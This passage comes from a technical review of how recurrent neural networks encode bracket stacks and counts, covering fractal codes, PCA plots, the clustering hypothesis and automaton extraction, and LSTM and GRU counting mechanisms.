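The spacing shrinks exponentially with depth, so deeper stacks need more numerical precision. Bates (2026) built working networks of this kind in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*. One version uses base 40, so each pop multiplies any rounding error by 40, and 64-bit numbers allow about nine reliable pops, enough for a string of eight brackets. Base 4 suits computers much better because each digit takes exactly two binary digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, so it can in principle hold twelve brackets without rounding.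 Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that when depth is limited, a fixed precision is enough for strings of any length.

Tabor used two units to store a stack with a three-symbol alphabet as a point in a Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies, and so on. Each symbol is assigned a corner of the triangle. Pushing a symbol moves the point halfway towards its corner, and popping it moves the point directly away from that corner to twice the distance. The half-size copy containing the point identifies the top symbol, the smaller copy within it identifies the next symbol, and so on down the stack. Since the state has only two dimensions, a plot on two principal components preserves all of its information.

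Tabor used this stack to process a language in which the phrase "a b c d" can contain copies of itself. Each copy traces the same triangular path, shifted slightly according to its level of embedding. Tabor compared these paths with the shifted paths in Elman's trajectories.

### What small networks learned

Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, looked for this kind of dynamics in trained networks with two state units, whose states can be plotted directly without PCA. In these networks, the input multiplies the state, so each symbol has its own update rule. The task was to predict the next symbol in strings of up to ten a's followed by the same number of b's.

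About 150 of 1,200 networks succeeded, and about 80 per cent of those oscillated. With each a, the state jumped from one side of a fixed point to the other, and its distance from that point shrank to about 0.68 of its previous value. The first b moved the state close to a different fixed point, and each later b multiplied its distance from that point by about 1.42, until the state crossed the boundary where the network predicted a new string. The two factors nearly cancel, much as dividing and multiplying by 3 do in the exact code. Another 15 per cent of the successful networks spiralled towards a fixed point during the a's and away from one during the b's.

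The oscillating networks had different states for "aaa" and "aaaaabb", although both strings have three unmatched a's. In this respect they resemble Hewitt and colleagues' simple network, whose state also encodes whether it last pushed or popped. The spiralling networks gave nearly the same state to strings with the same number of unmatched a's. After further training, the oscillating networks handled an average of 18.9 a's and the spiralling ones 12.6, even though the spirals look like the cleaner solution. When the distance shrinks to 0.68 of its previous value at each step, less than a thousandth of it remains after nineteen a's, so it is not surprising that performance failed around there.

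Balanced brackets of a single type were harder, because a string can open new brackets after closing some. None of 300 networks learned the task from random weights. Bodén and Blair had more success starting from networks that had already learned the simpler strings. With the best settings, six of 20 oscillating networks and five of 20 spiralling ones got all 20 test strings right. On 100 further strings, ten oscillating networks averaged 78 correct and ten spiralling networks averaged 52.

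Bodén and Blair call these solutions stack implementations. With only one kind of opening symbol, however, the stack state is just its depth, so the networks only had to count. They learned to contract and expand by matching amounts but never had to store different items in order. The abstract of *Fractal Analysis Illuminates the Form of Connectionist Structural Gradualness* (2013) points out a similar limitation in the wider evidence that trained networks form fractal codes, most of which comes from counting tasks. That study included mirror recursion, in which the second half of a string matches the first half in reverse order and the identity of each item matters.

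### Thirty-one stack states on two axes

The following calculation applies PCA to an idealised slot code for Dyck-(2,4), not to a trained network. The code has four slots with one unit each, numbered from the top of the stack. A unit is -1 for a round bracket, +1 for a square bracket and 0 for an empty slot.

In a long string from the random walk that Newman and colleagues used, the depths from 0 to 4 have probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Slot 1 is filled when the depth is at least 1, or 7/8 of the time, and slot 2 when the depth is at least 2, or 5/8 of the time. Each slot has a mean of zero, and its squared value is 1 when filled and 0 when empty, so its variance equals the fraction of time it is filled.

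| Slot, counted from the top | Variance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 43.75% |
| 2 | 5/8 | 31.25% |
| 3 | 3/8 | 18.75% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 6.25% |

The types of different open brackets are independent, so the slots are uncorrelated and the principal components are the slots in order. The first axis is the type of the top bracket and the second is the type of the bracket below it. Together they explain 75 per cent of the variance, a little more than in Newman and colleagues' trained networks.

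The plot shows seven clusters for 31 stack states. The empty stack is at the centre, and the two stacks with a single bracket are halfway along the left and right edges. The other stacks are in the four corners, with seven in each: one of depth 2, two of depth 3 and four of depth 4. The seven stacks in a corner coincide exactly on the plot, although the network stores every bracket. A reader could easily conclude from the plot that the network remembers only two brackets.

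The brackets that PCA misses lie along directions with non-negligible variance. The fractal code is a weighted sum of the same slots, with weights in the ratio 27 : 9 : 3 : 1, so the slot space contains a single direction along which all 31 stack states separate. That direction carries 42.2 per cent of the variance. PCA instead selects the direction that carries 43.75 per cent, which on its own separates the states into only three groups.

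### Two units per slot

The plot also depends on how each slot represents a bracket. In the code with +1 and -1, no linear direction tracks depth, because each slot averages zero at every depth. Depth can still be recovered by counting the filled slots.

The stack can also give each slot two units, one per bracket type, as in Hewitt and colleagues' simplest version. The difference between the units gives the bracket's type, and their sum shows whether the slot is filled. The first two components still show the same seven clusters in the same arrangement, but they now explain only about 56 per cent of the variance. The share drops because the filled-or-empty signals add variance outside these two components, not because the memory has changed.

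Most of that added variance lies along a direction in which the state's coordinate rises with each filled slot, with weights of about 1 : 2.4 : 2.4 : 1. This coordinate roughly measures depth, although the steps from depth 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are more than twice as large as the first and last steps. The direction is the third principal component and accounts for about 16 per cent of the variance.

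If the filled-or-empty signals were about 21 per cent stronger, the depth-like direction would account for more variance than the type of the second bracket and would appear in the plot. The plot would then have nine clusters, one for the empty stack and one for each combination of depth and top bracket. The empty stack would be at one end of the vertical axis, midway between the two types, as it is in the plots of trained networks. This similarity suggests that trained networks represent whether anything is on the stack more strongly than either idealised code does, but it does not show that they use this stack code.

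### Counting slots from the top or from the bottom

Hewitt and colleagues give two constructions, one that shifts the contents of memory at every step and one that leaves them in place. It might be possible to tell these algorithms apart from the geometry of their states.

With the four-unit code, it is impossible to tell from the point cloud which end of the stack the numbering starts from. Either way, a stack of depth d fills the first d slots with +1 or -1 and leaves the others at zero, and every pattern of a given length is equally common. Reversing the numbering only changes which stack has which pattern. For example, the point for `( [ [` in one code is the point for `[ [ (` in the other. The two clouds have the same points with the same frequencies, so they have the same covariance matrix and principal components. They are identical in all four dimensions, so plotting more components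 would not help.

Colouring the points by the top bracket shows which end of the stack slot 1 holds. If it holds the top, the colours split cleanly between left and right. If it holds the bottom, the horizontal axis shows the outermost bracket, which will be the last to close, and each corner cluster has 70 per cent of its points in one colour and 30 per cent in the other.

The path of a single string also differs between the two numberings. Here are the plotted coordinates for `( [ ( ) ] )` under each.

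| Symbol | Numbered from the top | Numbered from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | (-1, 0) | (-1, 0) |
| `[` | (+1, -1) | (-1, +1) |
| `(` | (-1, +1) | (-1, +1) |
| `)` | (+1, -1) | (-1, +1) |
| `]` | (-1, 0) | (-1, 0) |
| `)` | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the stack's contents shift, the point jumps between corners as the third bracket opens and closes, but if they stay in place, the point does not move, because the third bracket goes into a slot that the plot omits. A scatter plot of pooled states does not show this difference in movement, whereas Elman's word-by-word trajectories would have shown it.

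### Adding a clock

Finally, suppose the four-unit code gains a fifth unit that tracks position in the string. All strings are the same length, and the unit rises evenly from -1 at the start of each string to 1 at the end, so its value gives the exact position.

A quantity spread evenly between -1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, so the clock ranks fourth in variance, just behind slot 3. The clock is uncorrelated with the slots, since at every position a slot is as likely to hold +1 as -1. The plot on the first two components is therefore unchanged. It has the same seven clusters and does not show position. The share of variance explained by those two components falls from 75 to 64 per cent.

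If the clock runs from -R to R, its variance is R²/3. The clock ranks second once this exceeds slot 2's variance of 5/8, which happens when R is greater than about 1.37. The corners then disappear and the plot becomes three parallel stripes, one for each type of top bracket and one for the empty stack, with the points in each stripe in order of position. These stripes look much like length manifolds. Raising R from 1.36 to 1.38 therefore replaces the second bracket of the stack with the clock in the plot, although the network stores the same information in both cases.

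## Do hidden states reliably form clusters that match the task's states?

A stack with a depth limit has a finite number of possible contents, so a network that stores it exactly can use a finite number of hidden states, and a plot of them shows clusters. The clustering hypothesis is the assumption that the hidden states of trained networks also form separate clusters, each with one meaning for the task, although nothing guarantees this. Muškardin and colleagues named the hypothesis in 2024 and tested it on 1,950 networks. By then researchers had relied on it for about thirty years, mainly to turn trained networks into simpler machines that people can read.

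### From clusters to an automaton

The simpler machine is usually a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed, finite set of states. Each input symbol moves it from its current state to exactly one next state, and it accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. These machines recognise exactly the regular languages. One example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to track it, because each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

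To extract an automaton from a network, an analyst runs the network over many strings, saves the hidden states and groups them with a clustering algorithm. Each cluster becomes one state of the automaton. For example, if the network moved from a hidden state in cluster 3 to one in cluster 5 while reading the symbol b, the automaton gets an arrow labelled b from state 3 to state 5. Clusters where the network's output is "accept" become accepting states. A standard procedure then merges states that behave identically on all further input, which leaves the smallest, or minimal, automaton.

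Omlin and Giles (1996) extracted automata in this way from networks trained on regular languages. According to Muškardin and colleagues, Omlin and Giles also inspected the hidden states visually and proposed that the clusters were well separated. The method is still in use. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) uses recurrent networks as an intermediate step in building automata that write output as well as read input. It traces the basic procedure to work by Giles and others that predates the 1996 paper.

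*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the ideal case. The analyst lists every hidden state the network reaches, and if enough sequences lead to the same vector, eventually every transition leads to a vector already on the list. The listed states and the transitions between them then form an automaton that completely describes what the network does. In practice, two hidden states are rarely identical, so the analyst has to decide how close they must be to count as the same state.

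### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that closeness is the wrong test of whether two hidden states represent the same task state. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input. Two hidden states can be very close together and still produce different outputs for some future input, because the network's update may push them apart.

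He demonstrated this with a deterministic network of three units that received no input and produced A or B depending on the sign of its first unit. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region the network could reach. An analyst who treated the original ball as a single state would conclude that this state leads sometimes to A and sometimes to B, as if the network made random choices.

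In one of Kolen's simpler examples, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops any whole-number part. Suppose the analyst cuts the range into thirds called A, B and C. The number 0.1 becomes 0.2, which is still in A, but 0.2 becomes 0.4, which is in B. Cell A therefore leads to both A and B. Smaller cells have the same problem. With 1,024 equal cells, the numbers in any one cell spread over two cells at the next step, and two numbers that start 0.001 apart are about half the range apart after nine steps.

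The choice of cells can change what kind of machine the system seems to be. Kolen imagined a dot moving around a circle at constant speed while an observer records, at regular intervals, whether it is to the left or right of a line. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, and the lengths of neighbouring runs differ by at most one. The sequences produced by dots of many different speeds make up a context-free language, the kind that requires a stack, because the number of l's has to stay that close to the number of r's however long the runs are. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the dot moves as before, but the language becomes context-sensitive and a single stack can no longer handle it.

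Kolen illustrated the problem with a three-unit network whose weights were picked by hand, so his example shows that extraction can go wrong but not how often it does in trained networks. A stack stored in a single number has the same weakness in a milder form. In the base-3 code, popping a bracket triples the distance between two stacks that have the same top bracket. If an analyst used only three cells (round bracket on top, empty, square bracket on top), popping a round bracket could lead to any of the three. If the stack has a depth limit, this spreading stops after a few pops and a large enough number of cells gives a correct automaton, but without a limit no finite number is enough. Wiles, Blair and Bodén (2001) make a similar distinction in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. They accept that recurrent networks can represent an automaton's states as regions of state space, but explain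 the networks' success on non-regular languages by the path the hidden state takes through that space.

Kolen had no objection to extraction when the goal is an automaton and the network will be discarded. The automaton can even outperform the network. Muškardin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Wang and others in which extracted rules classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. That is a good engineering result, but it also means the rules did not describe exactly what those networks were doing. For the same reason, the success of the automata in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that recurrent networks organise their hidden states much as automata do.

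Das and Mozer (1993) responded by building clustering into the network's training. Their network treats each hidden state as a discrete state corrupted by noise and learns to recover that discrete state. Other researchers changed how they extract automata from networks. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) mentions a method that builds an automaton directly from example strings, then merges two of its states only if their hidden states are within a set distance of each other.

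### Networks with clear clusters

A network can avoid Kolen's objection if its update pulls nearby hidden states together instead of pushing them apart. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained simple recurrent networks of this kind, with 20 units and random noise added to each unit's input. Noise changes a unit's output a lot when the output is near zero, where the tanh function is steep, but has little effect when the output is near -1 or 1, where the function is almost flat. Training therefore drove the outputs of active units toward -1 or 1, while a penalty on large weights kept the others close to zero.

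One of Oliva and Lago-Fernández's tasks was Tomita 3, a small test language of a's and b's in which an odd run of b's may not follow an odd run of a's. Only four units remained active, and the projection onto two principal components shows eight clusters. Each input symbol moved all the points in a cluster to the same next cluster. When they turned the eight clusters into an automaton and merged equivalent states, they got the minimal automaton for the language, which has five states.

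In another task, the network added two numbers in base 4, one pair of digits at a time, and the plot shows 14 clusters, again more than necessary. The hidden state only has to determine the digit to write and the carry to remember, which have eight possible combinations. The 14 clusters may instead come from the inputs, because two base-4 digits have seven possible sums and the incoming carry has two possible values.

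The clusters were also stable. When the researchers pushed a hidden state out of its cluster with random noise, it returned to the correct sequence of clusters within a few steps. The networks had trained on strings of at most 100 symbols but remained perfectly accurate on strings of a million, whereas an ordinary LSTM began to fail on Tomita 3 after around 300,000. This answers Kolen convincingly for these networks. However, the researchers had added noise during training to produce this behaviour, and in a network trained without it, a typical unit took values across the whole range from -1 to 1.

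Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, found clusters in the hidden states of a recurrent network trained on parity. The training strings had up to 40 symbols, and the best networks of this type were perfectly accurate on strings of up to 500. The plot shows four clusters, one for each combination of the running result and the last token, although two would have been enough for the task. The paper suggests that the network also learned the parity of the zeros, but this doesn't quite fit those labels. "0" and "00" have the same running result and last token, so they would share a cluster even though the parity of their zeros differs. A simpler explanation is that a recurrent network computes each hidden state directly from the latest input, which can leave a visible trace even if the task doesn't need it. Even an untrained network's states can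 cluster by recent symbols.

Both of these studies found more clusters than the minimal automaton has states, but Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) found signs of fewer in *Representing Formal Languages*. They trained networks on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states, and then trained classifiers to identify the automaton's state from the network's hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the automata got larger. Non-linear classifiers did no better than linear ones.

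The linear classifiers did much better once the researchers merged some of the automaton's states, treating them as one. They merged two at a time, always choosing the pair that gave the highest accuracy. Any merger makes classification easier, so they also tried random mergers, which helped less. The chosen groups often made sense. In a language of simplified email addresses, for example, two states that both read a run of the letters a to d, at different places in the address, were among the first to merge.

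These results suggest that a network may represent groups of states better than individual ones. However, any two states of a minimal automaton respond differently to at least one continuation, so a network that had merged them would misclassify some string. The networks trained on only 1,000 strings per language, so they may well have made such errors, or the distinction may have survived in a form that the classifiers missed. Even a successful linear classifier shows only that a flat boundary separates two groups of points. The points may not form clusters, since they could lie evenly right up to the boundary on both sides.

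### A test on 1,950 networks

Muškardin and colleagues used unsupervised clustering to look for clusters in the hidden states. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to decide whether strings of 1 to 15 symbols belonged to a language. They used 59 regular languages, with automata of up to 12 states, and 15 context-free languages, including Dyck languages and their variants. They ran 2,000 new strings through each network, which gave about 10,000 different hidden states, and recorded the correct automaton's state at every step.

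Their ambiguity score measures how mixed each cluster is. For a cluster k, let $p_q$ be the fraction of its hidden states that belong to automaton state q, and let |Q| be the number of automaton states. Then

$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_q p_q \log_{|Q|} p_q$

A cluster scores 0 if all its hidden states come from one automaton state, and 1 if they come evenly from all the automaton states. The score for a whole clustering is the average of its clusters' scores, weighted by cluster size. Suppose 100 hidden states come from an automaton with states A, B, C and D, and an algorithm finds three clusters.

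| Cluster | Contents | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 from A | 0 |
| 2 | 15 from B and 15 from C | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 from D | 0 |

The second cluster scores 0.5 because $\log_4 2 = 0.5$. It holds 30 per cent of the hidden states, so the weighted score is 0.15. Splitting the first cluster in two would leave the score unchanged. This is deliberate, because a network may use several clusters for one state, as the parity network did. But the score can therefore be low just because the clusters are tiny. If every hidden state had its own cluster, the score would always be 0.

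The table below gives results for the 1,350 networks that learned a regular language with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Here n is the number of states in the minimal automaton, and a perfect clustering scores 0. K-means divides the points into however many clusters the analyst chooses. Mean shift groups points around dense regions, and produces more clusters when the analyst sets a narrower search width.

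| Method | Average number of clusters | Perfect clusterings | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, n clusters | 8.5 | 49 | 4% |
| K-means, 2n clusters | 16 | 209 | 15% |
| K-means, 4n clusters | 33 | 432 | 32% |
| K-means, 8n clusters | 67 | 783 | 58% |
| Mean shift, narrowest width | 391 | 1,331 | 99% |

K-means with n clusters recovered the automaton states in only 4 per cent of the networks. It should usually have succeeded if each state had one compact, well-separated cluster. With 8n clusters, the average ambiguity was 0.018, so most clusters were nearly pure, but a minority of networks still had high ambiguity, up to 0.67.

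The 99 per cent for mean shift is much weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems. The method is slow, so Muškardin and colleagues gave it only a quarter of the hidden states, or about 2,500 per network. In some networks it divided them into almost 1,500 clusters, fewer than two hidden states per cluster on average. Such small clusters are bound to be nearly pure, and they don't simplify anything, since the automata had at most 12 states. The researchers acknowledge this. The weakness matters more because mean shift at this setting was the only clustering method that passed their statistical test for low ambiguity in 95 per cent of networks.

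The researchers used different labels for the context-free languages. These languages are recognised by pushdown automata, which combine a finite set of control states, which the paper calls locations, with a stack. Each hidden state was labelled in three ways: by location alone, by location and stack size, and by location and top stack item. The researchers didn't use the full contents of the stack because the description would then have had too many labels to be of much use.

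None of the three labels worked well. K-means with 8n clusters was perfect in 16 of 600 networks with either stack label, which the paper gives as 2.6 per cent, and in 10 with location alone. The stack labels did this poorly even though their larger n raised the average number of clusters, from 44 to 131 for stack size. Average ambiguity was about 0.24 for all three labels. Mean shift produced over a thousand clusters on average but was perfect in only 43 per cent of networks for location and 11 to 14 per cent for the stack labels, so too few clusters aren't the only reason for the failure.

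Among the networks trained on regular languages, the more accurate ones also tended to have purer clusters, with a correlation of -0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity. Among the context-free networks, the correlation was -0.01. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume that even an accurate network forms clusters if its language is more complex than a regular one.

The second correlation may arise partly because accuracy is a poor measure of learning in these languages. Of the 65,536 strings of eight brackets of two types, only 224 are balanced. Unless the sampling strongly favoured balanced strings, a network with no usable stack could score very well on a Dyck language by rejecting almost everything. Its hidden states need not cluster by stack contents, despite its high accuracy. The study shows that clusters often fail to match the state of the correct pushdown automaton,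 but it is less clear how often this happens in networks that have learned to use a stack.

### Stack contents without clusters

A network can store its stack accurately without forming a cluster for each stack state. If the clock in the idealised four-slot stack code runs from -10 to 10, the sign of the first slot still gives the top bracket at every step, so a linear probe would read it perfectly. But k-means groups points by distance, and two states at the same position that differ only in the top bracket are 2 apart, while two states with the same stack at the start and end of a string are 20 apart. With only a few clusters, k-means would mostly divide the states into early, middle and late groups, each containing many different stacks.

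Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a small feedforward network to read stack depth from an LSTM's cell state, and it was right every time, including on new data. They read individual stack elements with classifiers trained together with the LSTM, which makes that result weaker evidence. The depth result doesn't have this problem if the LSTM was already trained when they added the feedforward network, as their description suggests.

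Their LSTMs also had to predict the legal next symbols at every step, which requires knowing the top bracket and whether the stack is empty. The networks in the clustering study only had to accept or reject, which puts much less direct pressure on a network to keep track of either. This could explain why even logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the correct labels, perfectly separated the states in only 5 to 7 per cent of Muškardin and colleagues' context-free networks, compared with 91 per cent of those trained on regular languages.

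Takashiro and colleagues provide better evidence on deeper stack elements, because they froze their networks before training the probes. They trained linear probes, one for each stack position, on Dyck-(30,5) strings of 10 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 2,560 symbols. In their best network, the probes still recovered all five open brackets. That network's output at any moment depends only on the top bracket, so it must have been storing the others for later use. In the standard architectures, the probes mostly recovered only the top bracket, or became less accurate the longer a bracket had been open.

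They also tested strings with up to ten open brackets, twice the maximum in training. They retrained the probes to cover the extra positions but did not change the network's weights. The stack was again more readable in their network than in the standard architectures, which suggests that their network had learned something more general than a fixed list of familiar stack states.

Dyck-(30,5) has about 25 million stack states, too many to look for a cluster for each one. Visiting every state once would take nearly 10,000 strings of 2,560 symbols, even if no state repeated. Five probes with 30 possible outputs each can cover all of them. Takashiro and colleagues also published principal-component plots, in which the best network's path keeps returning to the same places as a string repeats a pattern of opening and closing brackets. But they point out that the probes support their interpretation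 more directly.

### What a whole string does to the stack

The number of clusters to expect depends on how the network computes as well as on the language. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) studied a model that combines neighbouring symbols into pairs, neighbouring pairs into fours, and so on, until one vector represents the whole string, instead of reading the string from left to right. Each vector in their plots therefore represents a complete string, not a hidden state from one step of an ordinary recurrent network.

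One task was to recognise balanced strings with a single type of bracket and at most six open at once. An automaton that reads from left to right needs eight states, one for each depth from 0 to 6 and one for strings that have already broken a rule. A model that combines pieces from the middle of a string needs more, because it has to represent each piece's effect from every possible starting depth.

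For example, `()` and `)(` both leave the depth unchanged, but they are not interchangeable. The first fails if the stack is already full, and the second fails if it is empty. Strings that have the same effect from every starting state form a class, and these classes, together with the rule for combining them, make up what mathematicians call the language's syntactic monoid. If n is the depth limit, the number of classes is

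$1 + \frac{(n+1)(n+2)(2n+3)}{6}$

which is 15 for a limit of two and 141 for a limit of six.

Pert and colleagues found that the vectors clustered by class. They ran k-means with different numbers of clusters and calculated the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For a model trained on strings of up to 150 symbols, the score peaked at exactly 141 clusters. This matches a number that theory had fixed in advance, which a count of clusters in a plot does not. A model trained on strings of up to 40 symbols showed no clear peak, and models trained at that length also generalised less well, with 98.5 per cent accuracy on longer strings. The analysis covered only one language and strings of no more than 12 symbols.

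The result also shows why a mismatch with the minimal automaton doesn't necessarily mean a model has failed to learn the task. An analyst who expected eight clusters would have judged this model's 141 a poor fit, even though its way of computing requires them.

### Why bracket networks with a depth limit can form clusters

Brackets are the standard example of a context-free language, but they require an unlimited stack only if they can nest to any depth. Dyck-(2,4) limits the depth to four, which gives it 31 stack states, and an automaton with those states plus one for illegal strings recognises it exactly. It is therefore a regular language, and the clusters in Newman and colleagues' plots are consistent with Muškardin and colleagues' favourable results for regular languages and don't contradict the poor results for context-free ones.

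The distinction between regular and context-free languages can't be the whole explanation, though. In the large clustering study, the training strings had at most 15 symbols, so no stack in training could hold more than 15 brackets, and a finite set of strings is always regular. The number of stack states and how often each occurs in training probably matter more. Newman and colleagues' training set contained about a million positions, so even the rarest stack states, the 16 with four open brackets, would each have occurred around 8,000 times. By contrast, two types of bracket and a depth of up to 15 allow 65,535 possible stacks, most of which would be rare or absent in a training set of 50,000 short strings. One could test this explanation by raising the depth limit step by step while keeping the architecture, the task and the amount of training the same.

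The ambiguity score would also provide a measurement that the bracket plots lack. An analyst could cluster the 20-dimensional hidden states of a Dyck-(2,4) network, label each hidden state with its full stack state, and calculate how much the clusters mix different stack states. Finding several clusters per stack state would not be surprising, since Hewitt and colleagues' hand-built simple network has 45 hidden states for the same 31 stacks. For the +EOS network, comparing short and long strings would show whether different stack states start to share clusters at the lengths where the network starts to close brackets incorrectly.

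## How do recurrent networks track length, and how does a count look when projected?

If stack depth is limited, each stack state can have its own cluster. Counts are ordered, and each new symbol changes a count by the same amount, so the natural way to store a count is as a position along a line. A network's architecture largely determines how evenly it can space the points on that line and how far the line can extend.

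### Adding and blending

For one entry of an LSTM's cell state, the update is

$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t$

Here $f_t$ is the forget gate and $i_t$ the input gate, both between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content, between -1 and 1. With both gates at 1, new content of 1 raises the count by one and new content of -1 lowers it by one. Setting only the input gate to 0 leaves the count unchanged, and setting both gates to 0 resets it to zero. Weiss and colleagues note that these settings all lie at the ends of the gates' ranges. The functions that compute the gates are almost flat there, so the weights do not have to be exact.

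A GRU has one gate, g, for both jobs:

$h_t = g_t h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t)\tilde{h}_t$

A GRU can add new content to a hidden-state entry only by erasing some of the old. Suppose the gate stays at 0.9, so each step keeps 90% of the old value, and the new content stays at 1. Starting from 0, the entry moves to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. The first step raises it by 0.1, the twentieth by 0.0135 and the fiftieth by less than 0.0006. Higher counts still give higher values, but the values for large counts are nearly the same.

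Weiss and colleagues consider a GRU that counts by dividing one entry of its hidden state by a constant at each symbol. They say the GRU could not reverse this operation and would need a second entry to count back down. In Bodén and Blair's two-unit networks, distances shrank by a constant factor and then grew back. These networks could count in both directions because each symbol had its own update rule.

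In *Counting in Language with RNNs*, Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018) trained LSTM and GRU networks on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n from 1 to 10. Each network had only two units, so they could plot one against the other without projection. In the LSTM, each a moved the cell state about 0.4 in the same direction. The first b shifted it sideways, and each b moved it one step back, until it was near its starting height and the network predicted the end of the string. The GRU's path had a similar layout, but its steps became shorter with every a.

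The LSTM in that plot was a variant whose gates also read the cell state directly. Two of 20 such networks still worked for n above 100,000. Ordinary two-unit LSTMs never got past n = 32 and averaged about 19. Two-unit GRUs averaged about 5, although the best reached 40. The researchers also gave the GRU separate gates for keeping and adding, so it could add without erasing, but it did no better. The blending gate is therefore a better explanation for the shape of the GRU's path than for the whole difference in performance.

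Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit networks on the same language with n up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256, after which it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one b too many. The GRU was already accepting an extra b at n = 39, well within its training range. The LSTM failed because its gates never quite reached 1, so it might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b. If the LSTM fails once the accumulated error reaches half a step, failure just after n = 256 implies a mismatch of about 0.2 per cent of a step per symbol.

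### Counters in trained LSTMs

Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, looked for counters because translation networks produced sentences of about the right length without a special mechanism for it. They began with a toy network of four LSTM units that read a string of up to nine a's and b's and then wrote it out again. One cell-state entry fell by about 1 for each letter read, reaching about -7 after seven letters, and rose by about 1 for each letter written. When it returned to zero, the network predicted EOS. The sign is arbitrary, so the entry was in effect counting up while reading and down while writing.

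On new strings of up to 14 letters, the toy network sometimes confused an a with a b but never got the length wrong. Given 28 b's, it produced 27, because its steps for counting up and down were not exactly equal.

The full English-to-French network had two layers of 1,000 units. Shi and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the cell-state entries to the number of words read so far. The R², or share of the variation in length that the prediction accounts for, was 0.990 in one layer and 0.981 in the other. No single unit did nearly as well. In the second layer, the best unit reached 0.894 and the best ten together reached 0.958. Shi and colleagues also plotted two of the most informative units as the network wrote a sentence, and concluded that these units contributed to the decision to stop but did not work as a simple switch. This makes sense because a French sentence can be longer or shorter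 than its English original.

*LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (Liu, Levy and colleagues, 2018) studied a task that requires little besides counting. The network read a sequence of fixed length and had to name the middle word. A 100-unit LSTM trained on 300-word sequences of real text did this perfectly, and its cell state predicted the time step with an R² of 0.998. The two most predictive individual units had R² values of 0.919 and 0.901. Their activations rose steadily until the middle word, then fell to nearly zero.

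A unit whose value rose until the middle word and was zero afterwards would have an R² of only 0.2 over the whole sequence. The R² values for single units therefore presumably cover only the steps up to the middle word, after which counting is no longer necessary.

Whether the network learned the task depended on the training data. LSTMs trained on words drawn uniformly at random failed on sequences of more than ten words, even with 800 units. Liu and colleagues suggest that with real text, approximate solutions can reduce the error early in training, whereas with random words only the full solution does.

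In both of these studies, counting helped the network do its task. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, found length counters in networks that did not need them. One of their languages mixed six kinds of bracket, each balanced on its own but free to cross the others, so `( [ ) ]` was legal. The network had to predict the set of legal next brackets, which takes six separate counts but no stack. In an LSTM with eight units, six cell-state entries closely followed the six depths. In some networks, however, certain units counted the length of the input, although the legal next brackets never depend on it.

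The update equation suggests how this can happen. If an entry's gates are open and its new content is roughly constant, it will rise or fall steadily whether or not anything uses the result. Suzgun and colleagues do not report how many units behaved this way or whether changing them affected the output.

They also showed how different counting is from keeping a stack. With one kind of bracket, the median LSTM got every string of 52 to 100 symbols right after training on strings of up to 50, and the median GRU got 84 per cent right. An LSTM with a single unit was enough for this task. With two kinds of bracket that had to nest properly, the median four-unit LSTM got only 0.2 per cent of the long strings right. Bhattamishra and colleagues later found that larger LSTMs do much better on such strings, so the failure may have come partly from the networks' small size.

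### What the tanh does to a count

All of these counters are in the cell state. The tanh that produces the hidden state maps large counts to nearly equal values. The table shows this for a cell-state entry that counts down to zero in steps of one, with the output gate fully open.

| Steps left | Cell state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.964 |
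| 1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

In a plot of the hidden state, all counts of three or more would be in almost the same place, while the last few steps would be spread out. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so this entry is identical for all counts of ten or more.

This is less of a handicap if the network counts down. The output function reads only the hidden state, and it has to distinguish one step left from zero, where the tanh is steepest, but not 20 from 30. The same effect may contribute to the jump that Shi and colleagues reported in the probability of EOS, from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ and then to 0.998, although the function that converts scores to probabilities also sharpens small differences.

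Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* that saturation also helps the network count. The gates read the previous hidden state, so once it stops changing, the gates stay steady and the cell state can keep adding equal steps. But a classifier that reads the same hidden state gets very little information about the count.

The networks classified each string as inside or outside the language only after reading all of it. In one plotted LSTM, trained on balanced brackets of a single type, the cell state counted a run of opening brackets, then collapsed at the first closing bracket. After that, the cell and hidden states moved together.

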